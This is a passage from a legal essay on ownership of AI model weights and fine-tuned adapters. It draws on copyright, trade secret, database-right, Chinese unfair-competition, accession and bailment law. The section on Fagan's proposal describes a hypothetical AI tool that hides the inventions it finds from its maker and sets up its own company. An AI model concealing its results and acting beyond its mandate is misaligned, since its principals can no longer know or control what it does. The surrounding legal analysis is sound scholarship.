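The ruling may be overturned. On 16 December 2025, the same judge gave Getty permission to appeal in a short High Court judgment, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*. She wrote that "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" on the meaning of "infringing copy", and that no court had considered the question for an AI model. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

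If Getty wins, whether a model infringes could depend on how people get it. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that only the downloadable version brings the weights into the UK, so a model on foreign servers would presumably not infringe. Open-weight developers would bear most of the risk, along with licensees that distribute merged files. A licensee that distributed only an adapter would have a better defence, because it could have made the adapter without copying any of Getty's pictures.

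The High Court's reasoning also depends on Getty's concession that the weights stored no copies, so it would not settle a case in which a rights holder showed that a model had memorised its work and could reproduce it closely.

Stability's winning argument, that weights are only learned patterns, is a little awkward for a developer that wants to own its weights. It prevents the people whose work went into the training from claiming the weights, but it also makes it harder for the developer to present them as its own expression. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a work can be original without copying anyone, but a developer would still rather not argue both in the same case.

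### Trade secrets

Trade secret law doesn't require an author or any expression. In the United States, information qualifies if it has economic value because it is secret and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of a closed model fit this definition well. They are valuable partly because competitors don't have them, and the developer keeps them on guarded servers. A developer can give copies to several licensees without losing the secret, as long as each one agrees to confidentiality and protects the files. The per-licensee marks that Liu and colleagues propose would help the developer trace a leak.

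McCabe notes that the protection doesn't cover independent discovery or reverse engineering. A competitor that trains an equally good model from scratch therefore owes nothing. Distillation from a model's outputs is harder to classify. It resembles reverse engineering, but service terms commonly forbid customers from using outputs to train competing systems.

Publishing model weights permanently ends any trade secret in them. In the hospital case, the developer therefore has no trade secret in its base weights, but the licensee may well have one in what it added, provided it runs the agent on its own servers or holds its customers to confidentiality. A separate adapter is the easiest to protect because nothing in the file is public. A merged file contains the public weights, so anyone who obtains it can subtract them and recover the licensee's changes.

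A Chinese court has held that a complete technical process can remain secret even if the public knows some of its parts. The case, described in China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*, concerned a process for purifying an enzyme. If other courts reason the same way about weights, a licensee that used 2×10²² FLOP could have a trade secret while the developer, which used 3×10²⁶, has none.

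### The EU database right

Since 1996, EU law has protected databases whose makers invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents, even if no creativity was involved. The maker can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of the contents for 15 years. Only people and companies based in the EU qualify, so an American developer couldn't use this right.

Under this law, a database is a collection of independent materials that are arranged systematically and can be accessed individually. Wolters Kluwer argues that weights could qualify because a simple search can find any single number in the file and the EU's Court of Justice reads the definition broadly. In *Verlag Esterbauer*, the court held that a topographical map can be a database. It also judged the value of extracted material by its worth to anyone interested in it, not just to a typical user,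 and many people are interested in model weights.

The investment test is a bigger problem. The court has held that only money spent on collecting existing material counts, not money spent on creating it, and training a model looks like creating material. Wolters Kluwer replies that the weights represent information already in the training data, so training collects and organises that information.

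This reply isn't very convincing. Almost any new data derive from something that existed before, so accepting it would leave little of the court's distinction between collecting and creating. The materials must also be independent, meaning that one can separate them without destroying their informative value. A single point copied from a map still shows where a church is, but one weight out of 175 billion has no informative value on its own.

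If a court did accept the argument, anyone using a merged model that retained a substantial part of the original weights would need the developer's permission, even if they had never agreed to the licence. Fine-tuning might also start a new 15-year term if it made a substantial change and involved a substantial new investment, although it is unclear whether the result would be the same database or a new one. An adapter distributed alone should fall outside the right, because it includes none of the developer's weights.

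### A Chinese ruling on copied parameters

A Chinese court has protected weights without deciding that they are anyone's property. In June 2020 Douyin, the company behind China's version of TikTok, launched an effect that turned users' faces into manga characters in real time. Douyin had trained the model behind the effect on drawings it commissioned from artists, paired with data from real people. Less than two months later Yiruike launched a very similar effect in its B612 app. Douyin sued for more than 5 million yuan, alleging that Yiruike had copied the model's structure and parameters.

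China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* reports that Douyin won on appeal on 31 March 2025. The court protected the model under Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, not under copyright law. It reasoned that Douyin had invested heavily in the model and gained a competitive advantage from it, and that Yiruike had avoided the cost of the drawings and training by taking the result.

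The court considered whether Yiruike could have had access to the model, how closely the two models matched and whether there was evidence of independent development, rather than requiring direct proof of copying. The models' structures and the data in their layers were almost identical, and Yiruike couldn't show that it had developed its own model, so the court inferred that it had copied. China's Supreme People's Court listed the ruling as a "typical case" in September 2025, which encourages other courts to follow it, although China has no common-law system of binding precedent.

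The same reasoning could support a licensee's claim. A security company that paid to train an adapter has also made an investment, and a competitor that copied the adapter would avoid that cost. A developer that had released its weights openly would have more trouble, because the court objected that Yiruike used Douyin's model without permission, and an open licence gives permission to anyone who follows its terms. The right also depends on unfair conduct between competitors. Douyin could stop a rival that took its customers, but it isn't clear that it could have stopped a hobbyist who used the model at home.

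### Control by contract

McCabe, a former in-house lawyer who negotiated technology contracts for twenty years, argues that copyright deliberately leaves a model's learning unowned, but that AI companies have used contracts to gain much the same power over it as ownership would give them. He calls the results "contractual derivatives" and thinks people who look for a property right overlook this current source of control.

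The vendor can control the weights through a combination of contract terms, without ever stating that it owns them. The contract describes the model as a service, so the customer buys the use of it and never receives the model itself. The customer gets the "output", defined as the text or images the model returns, and the vendor reserves every other right. The contract also assigns all improvements to the vendor, whoever contributed them, and forbids the customer to extract the model or train a competing model on its outputs.

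McCabe gives the example of a bank that licenses a fraud-detection model. Training on the bank's transactions and fraud labels makes the model much better. The contract gives the vendor ownership of all "derivatives and improvements", and the vendor later sells the improved model to the bank's competitors. The bank created much of the new capability, in the sense that the improvement needed its data, but it has no right to take that improvement elsewhere.

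He wants judges to ask three questions before enforcing such a clause. Does it give one side exclusive control of learning that copyright leaves free? When the other side signed, could it tell what it was giving up and what that was worth? Would enforcement defeat the purpose of keeping functional knowledge out of copyright? A clause that fails these tests wouldn't automatically be void, but a court might read it narrowly or refuse to enforce part of it. American appeals courts disagree about how far a contract may restrict what copyright permits.

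McCabe accepts that there is force in the objection that banks have lawyers and can bargain, but he says that even large customers negotiate over price and almost never over learning, because they can't observe how much their use improves the model. His evidence is mostly a handful of vendors' standard terms and his own experience, so it supports the claim that these clauses exist better than the claim that customers would object if they understood them.

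His account also fits hosted services much better than downloaded weights. A vendor that keeps the model on its own servers can enforce most of its terms by cutting off access. The developer in the hospital case gave up that power when it released the weights. A contract binds only the people who agree to it, so if a stranger copies the base weights from someone else and never accepts the licence, the developer must rely on copyright, where its claim is uncertain, or on whatever protection the law may give digital files as personal property. The licensee, by contrast, can keep its adapter on its own server and let nobody copy it.

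## Who owns an improved model under the law of accession?

When no contract settles who owns an improved model, the rules for ordinary movable property offer another possible answer. Accession is the part of property law that decides who owns a thing made from, or joined to, someone else's property. The cases concern wine, timber and livestock, so they apply to model weights only by analogy. But the dispute is much the same, in that one party supplied the material, another did the work that made it more valuable, and both want the result.

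### The Roman rules

Two schools of Roman jurists disagreed over who owned wine that one man made from another man's grapes. The Sabinians gave it to the owner of the grapes. The Proculians gave it to the maker because, in a line Waghorn quotes in *Specificatio's Raw Materials*, "what has just been made previously belonged to no one".

Justinian's *Institutes*, a sixth-century textbook with the force of law, took a middle course. In the translation published by the Ames Foundation, ownership depended on whether the new thing could be turned back into its materials. A silver cup belonged to the owner of the silver because it could be melted down, while wine belonged to its maker because it could not be turned back into grapes. A maker who had supplied some of the materials owned the product whether or not it could be turned back.

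When someone joined two things without making a new one, the lesser thing became part of the greater. If a man wove another's purple thread into his own cloth, he owned the thread, even if it was worth more than the cloth. If the thread had been stolen, its former owner could sue the thief for compensation. A poem written on another man's parchment belonged to the owner of the parchment, even if the letters were gold. But a painting on another man's board belonged to the painter, because it seemed absurd to treat a masterpiece as an accessory to a worthless plank. It is hard to find one principle that explains both the poem and the painting.

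Mixtures had their own rules. If two people's wine ran together, they owned the mixture in common, whether or not they had meant to mix it. Grain mixed without both owners' consent didn't become common property, because each grain was still a separate thing. A judge could award each owner a share.

American courts give an animal's young to the owner of the mother, even if the father belongs to someone else. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, quotes a Mississippi case, *Carruth v. Easterling* (1963), for this general rule and its qualification, "in the absence of an agreement to the contrary". Young born while someone else is hiring the mother raise a further question under the law of bailment.

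### Hoops, whiskey and firewood

The best-known American case, the Michigan Supreme Court's *Wetherbee v. Green* (1871), concerned 158,000 barrel hoops. George Wetherbee had bought timber from Sumner, who had once owned a share of the land and had his co-owner's permission to sell. Wetherbee had checked the title records, but they didn't show that Sumner had since sold his share. The standing trees were worth $25, and the hoops he made from them were worth nearly $700. The landowners sued for the hoops and won at trial, where the court refused to hear Wetherbee's evidence that he had acted in good faith.

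Justice Cooley, writing for the Supreme Court, ordered a new trial. If Wetherbee could prove his good faith, he would own the hoops and owe the landowners only damages for the trees. Cooley was unimpressed by tests based on whether an observer could still recognise the original material. Someone might trace a piece of wood into a church organ, he wrote, but nobody would defend a rule that gave the organ to the owner of the wood. He thought it more important to ask "how much the property or labor of each has contributed". If the landowners had taken the hoops, they would have received 28 times the value of their loss, at the expense of a man who had made an honest mistake.

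Good faith mattered because of cases like *Silsbury & Calkins v. McCoon & Sherman*, which New York's highest court decided in 1850. Distillers had made whiskey from corn that belonged to a man named Wood. The court held that if the distillers had known the corn was Wood's, he owned the whiskey, however much the corn had changed. Any other rule, it said, could treat a thief better than an honest buyer. A thief who smelted stolen ore would keep the iron, because smelting had changed the ore into something else, but an innocent buyer who forged stolen iron into cutlery would lose the cutlery, because a smith could still turn it back into iron.

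Cooley considered a much smaller improvement in *Isle Royale Mining Co. v. Hertin* (1877). Hertin and his partners had mistakenly cut firewood on a mining company's land and stacked it by a lake. The company took the wood, which was worth a little under $3 a cord, of which cutting and hauling accounted for a little under $2. The jury awarded Hertin the cost of his labour, but the Supreme Court reversed the judgment. Hertin didn't own the wood, because his work had only about tripled its value, and the company owed him nothing for the work. The company might have preferred its trees standing, and Cooley thought that paying people for mistaken work would encourage carelessness.

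A 28-fold increase in value was enough to transfer ownership to an honest maker, but a threefold increase was not. The two cases do not settle who owns the product when the increase falls between those figures.

English law is even less certain. Waghorn argues that the textbooks are wrong to say that the maker of a new thing clearly owns it. He finds no conclusive authority either way, and at least four rival tests of what counts as new: a transformation, a rise in value, a change in chemical composition, or an irreversible change. Courts and scholars haven't settled on a test.

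### Applying the factors to the hospital agent

The American cases depend mainly on good faith, change of identity and relative value, and separability also matters under the Roman rules. To apply these factors to the hospital case, suppose that the developer owns its base weights as a landowner owns trees, and that the licence does not cover modifications.

The licensee meets the good-faith requirement because it had actual permission, whereas Wetherbee only thought he did. Cooley added that a landowner who lets someone cut timber can't later turn that cutting into a trespass by withdrawing consent. By the same reasoning, a developer that withdrew its licence couldn't object to fine-tuning the licensee had already done. A company that fine-tuned stolen weights would be in the distillers' position, and the developer could claim the whole improved model. That is harsher than the copyright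 rule on unlawful derivative works, which would only deprive the company of protection for its additions.

Change of identity is harder to apply. Under Justinian's test, the merged model would belong to the developer, like the silver cup, because subtracting the adapter recovers the base. But the base weights are public, so anyone can recover them by downloading them again, however drastic the fine-tuning. If that counts as reversal, every change is reversible and the test doesn't distinguish much. Counting only exact subtraction wouldn't help either, since ownership could then depend on whether the licensee had rounded the merged numbers to save memory.

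Relative value favours the licensee if a court compares market prices, as Cooley did with the trees and hoops. A copy of the developer's weights costs nothing to download, so nearly all of the agent's price would come from the licensee's work. The developer would reply that it used 15,000 times as much computing, but Cooley didn't consider what it had cost to grow the trees. The developer's better argument is that the weights are free because it chose to give copies away, so their price is a poor measure of how useful they are. Cooley's wording about what each side "contributed" also raises the unsettled problem of attribution again.

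The price comparison would look different for a closed model. If a developer licensed its weights for $5 million and the licensee turned them into a product worth $12 million, the proportional increase in value would be closer to that of the firewood than to that of the hoops.

Separability gives the clearest results. If the licensee keeps its adapter as a separate file, it can unload the adapter and leave the base model as it was. Neither company's property has become part of the other's, so there is no reason to transfer ownership. The same is true of scaffolding, which is a separate program from the start. Only merging the adapter into the base model produces a single object that contains both companies' work.

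| If the licence is silent | Separate adapter | Merged weights | Scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the companies separate their work? | Yes, by unloading the adapter | Yes, with a copy of the base or the adapter, unless rounding has blurred the numbers | Yes, since the code never enters the weights |
| Is the base now a new thing? | No | Doubtful | No |
| Who contributed more value? | Needn't be decided | The licensee by market price, the developer by computing | Needn't be decided |
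| Who probably owns the licensee's work? | The licensee | The licensee if relative value governs, the developer if reversibility does | The licensee |

Accession assigns ownership of things, and a capability is not a thing. The adapter can't test networks without the base model, which does the job poorly on its own. When the two are separate files, each company can own its file without anyone owning the skill that appears when the files run together.

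A licensee that merges its adapter therefore takes a risk it could avoid by keeping the adapter in a separate file. It seems odd for ownership to depend on how an engineer saved the work. Cooley would probably have agreed, since he said the law on change of title didn't aim at "arbitrary distinctions, based upon mere physical reasons". On his approach, a court should compare what the two sides contributed, regardless of the file format.

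### Why give new things to the owner of old ones?

Merrill's *Accession and Original Ownership* gives the best-known modern explanation of why owning a cow should entitle someone to its calf. He describes accession as awarding a new resource to the owner of the existing property most prominently connected to it. He contrasts this with first possession, under which an unowned thing, such as a fish in the sea, belongs to whoever takes it first.

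First possession and accession both pick a single owner, whom outsiders can usually identify easily. But accession doesn't require anyone to race for the property or perform any act. It also makes the owner bear the gains and losses from managing the property. A farmer who knows that the calf will be hers has a reason to feed the pregnant cow. Merrill thinks this makes accession more efficient than first possession, at least where property rights are extensive and the law enforces them securely.

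The most prominent connection is easy to see for calves, but for the hospital agent it depends on the observer. An engineer would point to the base model, which makes up almost all of the file. A hospital's purchasing manager may know only the licensee's brand. Fagan quotes the philosopher David Hume's list of reasons for treating one part of a compound object as the main part: it may be larger, more durable, more valuable, more conspicuous, or more separate and independent. The base model is larger, but the licensee could argue that its own contribution is more valuable and conspicuous.

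Merrill's incentive argument doesn't clearly favour the developer either. If developers owned every improvement, they would have more reason to train good base models, but their licensees would have less reason to improve them. The farmer feeds both the cow and the calf, whereas in the hospital case the developer paid for the base model and the licensee paid for the fine-tuning.

Accession also tends to reward people for what they already have. Herstein (2010) notes in *Principles of First Title* that Merrill acknowledges this. Herstein adds that switching from first possession to accession can itself cause harm, and takes an example from Karl Marx's writing on the theft of wood. German peasants had long been able to gather fallen branches in other people's forests and keep them. A nineteenth-century reform gave the branches to the landowner. People who needed firewood to survive the winter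 became thieves, and five-sixths of all prosecutions in Prussia came to concern wood.

The stakes are lower for fine-tuned models, but public model libraries rely on a similar custom. People take a base model, change it and often publish the result, subject to the licence. If a court held that accession gave every model derived from a base model to the base model's developer, it would upset the plans of people who had relied on the old arrangement, whatever the merits of the new rule for future models.

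### Fagan's proposal

Fagan, a law professor in Houston, would apply accession to an AI system as long as someone can trace it to its originator, and first possession when nobody can.

Fagan's main example is a company called Parent, which builds an AI tool to find gaps between existing patents. Told only to generate profit, the tool finds some promising inventions, doesn't disclose them, and sets up its own company to sell medical software based on them. Existing law wouldn't allow a company with no people behind it, so Fagan assumes that the law has changed. He would still give the new company and its profits to Parent, because the new company depends entirely on what Parent created and Parent would invest less in such tools if it couldn't keep what they produced. He also rejects splitting the proceeds, because he thinks only full ownership encourages full investment.

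If an AI has lost any link to its maker and sits on a server that only one firm uses, Fagan would give it to that firm, since it probably came from there. If it runs on a rented cloud, he would give it to the first person who gains decrypted access, because the cloud company has no more reason than anyone else to improve it and a quick award puts someone in charge. Where an AI isn't worth the trouble of capturing, or is doing harm, a government or charity could offer a bounty. Fagan argues that this wouldn't discourage developers who lost an AI by accident, because they hadn't planned on losing it. If they hid their connection to avoid tax or liability, the law has all the more reason to find an owner who can pay.

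The proposal makes sense for stray agents, but it works less well for licensed models. Parent's only rival is its own software, which doesn't need a reward to keep working. A licensee can spend its money elsewhere, and it might never build the network-testing agent if the developer took everything. The argument against splitting is therefore much weaker when two parties have to invest.

Fagan's reliance on dependence is also a problem, because it would mean that the supplier of raw material wins every case. He reasons that Parent made the more valuable contribution because the spawned company couldn't exist without it. But the hoops couldn't have existed without the trees, and Cooley was still prepared to give them to Wetherbee.

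Traceability also raises problems. The hospital agent is easy to trace, but it traces to two companies, and Fagan's rule doesn't establish which of them is the originator. In other cases, a licensee could make a model untraceable by pruning or further training that erases the developer's watermark, and then present itself as the first possessor. A court would need to ask why the model couldn't be traced before rewarding the party that claimed it. Being first also means less when files are easy to copy, because two strangers could each decrypt a copy of the same stray agent on the same afternoon without either taking it from the other.

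### Where the analogy breaks down

That last difficulty affects accession too. Wetherbee cut down the trees, so the landowners no longer had them, and a court had to decide who got the only set of hoops. But when a licensee downloads and fine-tunes a model, the developer keeps its own copy unchanged, and if it claims the merged file, it is claiming something it never had.

The rule about calves fits this better, because the cow also survives. But the cow's owner usually bears the costs and risks of the pregnancy, and the developer bore none of the costs of the fine-tuning, which took place on the licensee's hardware and used the licensee's copy. In that respect the licensee looks more like the cow's owner, and the developer more like the bull's.

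Waghorn's own defence of giving new things to their makers also favours the licensee. He argues that people have good reason not to interfere with a maker's plans for a new thing, whereas the owner of the old material can no longer use it as he planned. Waghorn writes only about physical objects, but the case for the maker seems stronger with weights, because the licensee needs the modified copy to run its business and the developer can still use the original.

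The second difference is that a licensee has permission to use the model. Most of the American cases concern people who used another's property without a valid right to it, and accession applies by default when the parties have no agreement. In the hospital case, the two companies agreed to a licence that lets the licensee keep its modifications, which should end any argument about accession between them.

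Permission to modify a model can affect who owns the result, even if the licence doesn't address ownership. In *Borden v. Scottish Timber Products*, an English case that Waghorn discusses, a supplier sold resin to a chipboard maker on terms that it would keep ownership until the maker paid. The maker turned the resin into chipboard, as both sides had expected. The Court of Appeal held that the supplier's ownership ended when the resin became part of the board. A later judge suggested that the supplier had implicitly agreed that the maker would own the product. A court could similarly find that a developer implicitly agreed to let users own their fine-tuned models if it invited them to fine-tune its weights without saying who would own the result.

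The later judge was deciding *Glencore v. Metro Trading*, in which a storage company had blended several customers' oil into a different grade without their permission. He held that when someone blends several people's goods into a new product, those people own it jointly. The closest equivalent in modifying AI models is averaging the weights of models from several developers. The customers could calculate their shares from the amount and value of the oil each had stored, but nobody has a reliable way to measure how much each original model contributed to a merged one. Joint owners must also agree on how to use what they own, but the developers may never have heard of each other.

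The most serious problem is that the base weights may have no owner in the relevant sense. Publishing them ended any trade secret, and the copyright claim is weak, as *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) also argues. Accession extends an existing right to something new, so it can't apply if the developer has no right in the original. Merrill's condition that property rights be extensive and secure isn't met in that case either.

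Two recent British statutes on digital property give developers little help. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, which covers England and Wales, confirms that a thing can be property even if it falls outside the two traditional categories of physical things and rights enforced by suing, such as debts. It doesn't say that model weights qualify. The Digital Assets (Scotland) Act 2026 includes a test of rivalrousness, which broadly means that one person's use of the asset prevents others from using it. A bitcoin should pass, because someone who transfers it no longer has it. Model weights almost certainly fail, because thousands of people can use them at once. The licensee's adapter would probably fail too, since it is just as easy to copy.

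### What remains useful

A court is therefore unlikely to decide who owns the hospital agent by applying accession law as it would to barrel hoops. The reasoning in the old cases can still help with narrower disputes.

The whiskey case is relevant when someone steals a closed developer's weights. The developer has a trade secret claim, and the thief may argue that it should keep the improvements because it paid for them. A judge who followed the New York court would reject that argument and might order the thief to hand over or delete the whole improved model. A company that honestly believed it had a valid licence would deserve gentler treatment, such as being allowed to keep what it had built in return for a reasonable fee.

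When a licence is vague, comparing the value of the base model with that of the improvement can help decide who owns the result. English courts already hesitate to let a supplier of materials take a much more valuable product. Waghorn cites a case in which a clause called the product the supplier's "sole and absolute property", but the court treated the clause only as security for the unpaid price. A developer that wants to own its licensees' improvements would be wise to say so very plainly, and to expect a dispute if the improvement is worth far more than the base.

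The firewood case limits what an improver can demand. Suppose a company fine-tunes a closed model, wrongly but honestly believing that its licence allows this, and the developer gets the modified file back. Under Cooley's reasoning, the company couldn't charge the developer for the work, even if the developer used it. The company would need to show either that the developer had agreed to pay or that the improvement was large enough to make the model the company's property.

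## Is a licensee of a model a bailee?

Unlike most of the improvers in the accession cases, a company that licenses a model has permission to hold it, like a garage with a customer's car or a farmer with a hired cow. Bailment law governs such arrangements. The Law Commission's *Digital Assets* (2023), a law reform report for England and Wales, describes a bailment as an arrangement in which the owner (the bailor) delivers a thing to someone else (the bailee), who takes possession of it, often for a particular purpose. At the end, the bailee must return it or deal with it as the bailor directs. The bailor owns it throughout. A bailment doesn't need a contract, so a neighbour who looks after a bicycle for nothing is a bailee too.

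If a licensee were a bailee, the developer would have rights without having to write them into the licence, and would also take on some duties.

### What the bailee owes

A bailee must take reasonable care of the thing it holds. If the thing comes back damaged or not at all, English law makes the bailee prove that it was careful, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Volcafe v CSAV* (2018), a case about coffee beans that got wet at sea. That rule would help a company that finds its leaked model weights on a file-sharing site and doesn't know how the licensee was guarding them.

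The bailee must also keep to the agreed use. In *Lilley v Doubleday* (1881), a warehouse keeper agreed to store goods in one building but put some of them in another, where a fire destroyed them. He had to pay even though nobody showed he had been careless about the fire. A serious enough breach gives the bailor an immediate right to take the thing back. Estates Gazette reports a case in which a dishonest hirer put a car up for auction before he had finished paying for it. The finance company that owned the car successfully sued the auctioneers for conversion, the civil wrong of treating someone else's goods as one's own. Conversion doesn't require dishonesty or carelessness, so innocent buyers and auctioneers can be liable.

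These duties protect the bailor's property. They would help a developer whose weights had leaked, but not the hospital or its patients, because the agent injured them without damaging the model.

### What the bailor owes

The bailor's duties matter more to strangers. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, anyone who supplies something they know to be dangerous must take reasonable care to warn the people who will use it, unless those people can be expected to notice the danger. Anyone who supplies something for their own business purposes must also take reasonable care to look for dangers. So a friend who lends a ladder must mention a rung he knows is cracked, while a rental company must also check the rungs. A developer that gives its weights away to win customers for its other services is probably closer to the rental company.

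A bailor isn't liable for the bailee's carelessness just because it owns the thing. It may be liable if the bailee was its employee or agent, and some statutes make owners liable in other cases. New York, for example, makes car owners liable for the carelessness of people who drive with their permission, although the federal Graves Amendment of 2005 shields rental companies that were not themselves at fault.

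American courts have disagreed about who is liable for damage done by straying livestock. In 1881 the Supreme Court of New Hampshire held the owner of some sheep liable for damage they did while somebody else was keeping them. It thought this might cause less hardship than making the neighbour find out who had been in charge. Other courts put the liability on the keeper. The hospital could make the same argument as the New Hampshire court about AI supply chains, where the responsible party is much harder to identify. But the old rule was a form of strict liability for trespassing animals, and courts have not extended it to hired goods in general.

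A bailor can also be liable for its own carelessness in handing property to the wrong bailee. This is called negligent entrustment, and the usual example is lending a car to a drunk. The victim has to show that the owner knew, or had reason to know, that the bailee was likely to use the property dangerously, and that this danger led to the harm.

The developer in the hospital case didn't choose the licensee, which downloaded the weights like everyone else. The hospital could argue that a developer that gives a model to everybody will inevitably give it to some reckless people. But that is an objection to releasing the model at all, and it would have to succeed as an ordinary negligence claim. Negligent entrustment suits hosted models better. Suppose a provider had seen a customer's agent bring down two other networks and kept serving that customer. The provider would know about the danger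 and could have stopped it by closing the account. Liability for known dangers gives providers some reason not to look too closely at what their customers do, although "reason to know" limits how far deliberate ignorance can protect them.

### Who keeps the lambs?

An animal's young ordinarily belong to the mother's owner, but hiring out the mother can change that. In *Wood v Ash* (1586), an English case about a flock let for a term, the lambs went to the hirer. The Court of Appeal reached the same result for livestock on hire-purchase in *Tucker v Farm and General Investment Trust* (1966). The hirer was paying in instalments and would own the animals only at the end, but young born in the meantime belonged to him unless the agreement provided otherwise.

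In *Woods v. Charlton* (1883), a man named Foster had hired a farm and its stock for a fixed term, and the owners later claimed the calves and lambs born during it. The Supreme Court of New Hampshire cited *Wood v Ash* and found for Foster's side because he had paid for the full use of the animals and his labour had helped to produce the young. The court held that he could keep the calves and lambs for the same reason he could keep the milk and wool.

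Someone paid to look after animals is in a weaker position. In *Hasbrouck v. Buoton*, an 1871 New York case, George Hasbrouck was keeping another person's sheep until shearing time in return for the wool. The court held that he didn't own even the wool until he had finished the job.

A licensee that pays for the general use of a model looks like Foster. The earlier comparison with calves had to treat the licensee as the cow's owner, because it had paid for the fine-tuning. Under the hire cases, a hirer can keep the calf without ever owning the cow, but only if the hirer has bought the full use of the cow. A company licensed only to evaluate a model would therefore have a poor claim to keep a product it built from the model.

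A calf is also a separate animal, so the comparison suits an adapter but not merged weights, which are more like new tyres on a hired car. In the High Court of Australia's *Akron Tyre Company Proprietary Limited v Kittson* (1951), a hire-purchase agreement provided that accessories attached to a vehicle became part of it, and the tyres the hirer had fitted went to the vehicle's owner. So the contract can override the rule for hired animals in either direction.

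### Can anyone possess a file?

Bailment requires possession, and English law holds that nobody can possess information. The leading case is *Your Response v Datateam* (2014). Datateam, a magazine publisher, paid Your Response to manage its subscriber database. When the two fell out, Your Response refused to release the data until it was paid. It claimed a lien, which Olswang's *Tangible vs intangible* illustrates with a dry cleaner who keeps a customer's clothes until the bill is settled. The Court of Appeal held that a lien requires possession. Out-Law reports that the judges accepted that a company can control electronic information, but not that it can possess it. They acknowledged that extending the law might be beneficial but declined to do so.

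The Law Commission states that under current law there can be no bailment of intangible things. The hard drive that stores a file is different, because a person can physically hold it.

The UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* became law on 2 December 2025 and applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Under its one operative sentence, a thing is no longer disqualified as property "merely" because it falls outside the two traditional categories, but all other objections to digital property remain. The minister's speech in Parallel Parliament's *All 6 contributions to the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* confirms that Parliament left the courts to decide which assets qualify and what follows if they do.

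Model weights will probably fail on the first, because they lack the rivalrousness that the Scottish Act also tests for. For the same reason, the Law Commission concluded that digital files are not generally property. Of the 35 respondents on this point, 20 agreed and 7 disagreed. Researchers at Queen Mary University of London argued that passwords and user accounts let a person keep others out of a file. The Commission answered that being able to exclude people is separate from rivalrousness. Someone can still copy a locked spreadsheet or a guarded set of weights without taking it from its owner. The Commission accepted that someone might design a file that behaves differently.

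Even an asset that does qualify may get less protection than a tangible object. In *Yuen v Li* (2026), the High Court struck out the claimant's conversion claim over more than 2,300 bitcoin, worth at least £160 million according to Stephenson Harwood's *Crypto and conversion*. Reed Smith's *English High Court rules on limits of tort law in digital asset recovery* explains that an earlier House of Lords decision, *OBG v Allan*, had confined conversion to tangible goods, and the new Act hadn't reversed it. Criminal law offers broader protection. Lewis Silkin's *Cryptoassets conversion and the limits of available remedies* (2026) notes that the Court of Appeal has treated gold pieces in a video game as property that can be stolen, so a person could be imprisoned for stealing a digital asset even if the victim can't sue for conversion.

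English law may develop a substitute for possession. The Law Commission first thought a digital version of bailment was unnecessary, and 22 of the 29 responses agreed, but a minority that included two large law firms changed its mind. Under its revised view, courts could recognise that someone who controls a digital asset for another person has a limited property right, while the owner keeps a better one. One argument was that neither contract nor trust law deals well with informal arrangements, such as giving a friend the key to your bitcoin for safekeeping. In March 2026 an expert panel published guidance on what control means in practice, which Mayer Brown (2026) describes as non-binding. All of this concerns assets that only one person can use at a time, so it would apply to ordinary model weights only if courts first accepted them as property.

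American law has gone further. Louis Thyroff, an insurance agent for Nationwide, leased a computer system from the company and kept his own correspondence and customer records on it. When Nationwide ended his contract in 2000, it took the system back and locked him out. In *Thyroff v. Nationwide Mut. Ins. Co* (2007), the New York Court of Appeals held that he could sue for conversion of his data. But Legal Newsline's *New York High Court answers conversion question* quotes the court as limiting the ruling to stored records that were "indistinguishable from printed documents". That description fits a customer list but poorly fits a file of 175 billion numbers that only a computer can use, although another court might not care about the difference.

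Thyroff had also lost his records, whereas a developer still has its model after a licensee copies it. *Thyroff* is therefore more useful to a customer who has been locked out than to a developer worried about copying. In any case, the court didn't decide that Nationwide had been a bailee.

### Three ways to supply a model

The comparison with bailment works better for some arrangements than for others.

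| | Downloaded open weights | Weights installed at the customer's site | Fine-tuning on the provider's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the other side's material? | The licensee has a copy of the base | The customer has a copy of the base | The provider has the customer's data and tuned model |
| For what purpose? | Whatever the licence allows | The use named in the contract | Training and running the customer's model |
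| What happens at the end? | Nothing comes back | The customer deletes its copy | The provider deletes or exports, if the contract requires it |
| Closest ordinary arrangement | A gift with conditions | A hired machine | A warehouse |

The hospital licensee belongs in the first column because it made its own copy and the developer never expected to get anything back. Even a court willing to accept that files can be possessed would have trouble finding a bailment.

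Installed weights come closest to a bailment. The vendor knows who has them and what for, and the arrangement ends on a known date. Deleting the weights instead of returning them needn't rule out a bailment, since a bailee may deal with the thing as the bailor directs. But deletion is hard to prove, because a customer can delete one copy and keep another, whereas a garage that returns a car no longer has it.

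In the New York Supreme Court's *Hurd v. West* (1827), ownership of hired sheep depended on whether the hirer had to return the same sheep or only as many sheep of equal quality. If the hirer had to return the same sheep, the original owner still owned them. This distinction disappears for model weights, because every copy is the same. The vendor wants the customer to stop having the model, and sending back a file doesn't achieve that.

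The vendor can create a real bailment by supplying the weights on a server it owns, since the server is an ordinary physical object. The American Bankruptcy Institute describes an American rule called the merger doctrine, under which someone who wrongfully takes a disk or computer may also owe the value of the data on it. A customer that refused to return the server could therefore owe far more than the price of the hardware. The vendor would find it harder to sue on this basis if the customer copied the weights and returned the server on time.

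Hosted fine-tuning reverses the roles, because the base model never leaves the provider. The customer uploads its examples, and the provider holds both the examples and the resulting adapter. If files could be bailed, the provider would be the bailee, and its position would be closer to that of Hasbrouck, who had somebody else's sheep, than to that of Foster, who hired a farm. Being paid to look after the customer's material gives the provider no claim to what that material produces. English law doesn't treat the provider as a bailee, but *Your Response* still helps the customer, because the provider couldn't use a lien to withhold the files in a dispute over fees. Getting the files back may not help much, though, because a customer with the adapter but not the base model can't run the model it paid for.

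### Which duties belong in the contract?

Bailment law mostly doesn't apply to model licenses, so companies that want its protections have to write them into the license. The burden of proof is probably the most useful one to copy. If the weights leak from a customer's systems, the license could require the customer to show that it guarded them properly. The customer holds the access logs, and it will keep better ones if it knows it may need them.

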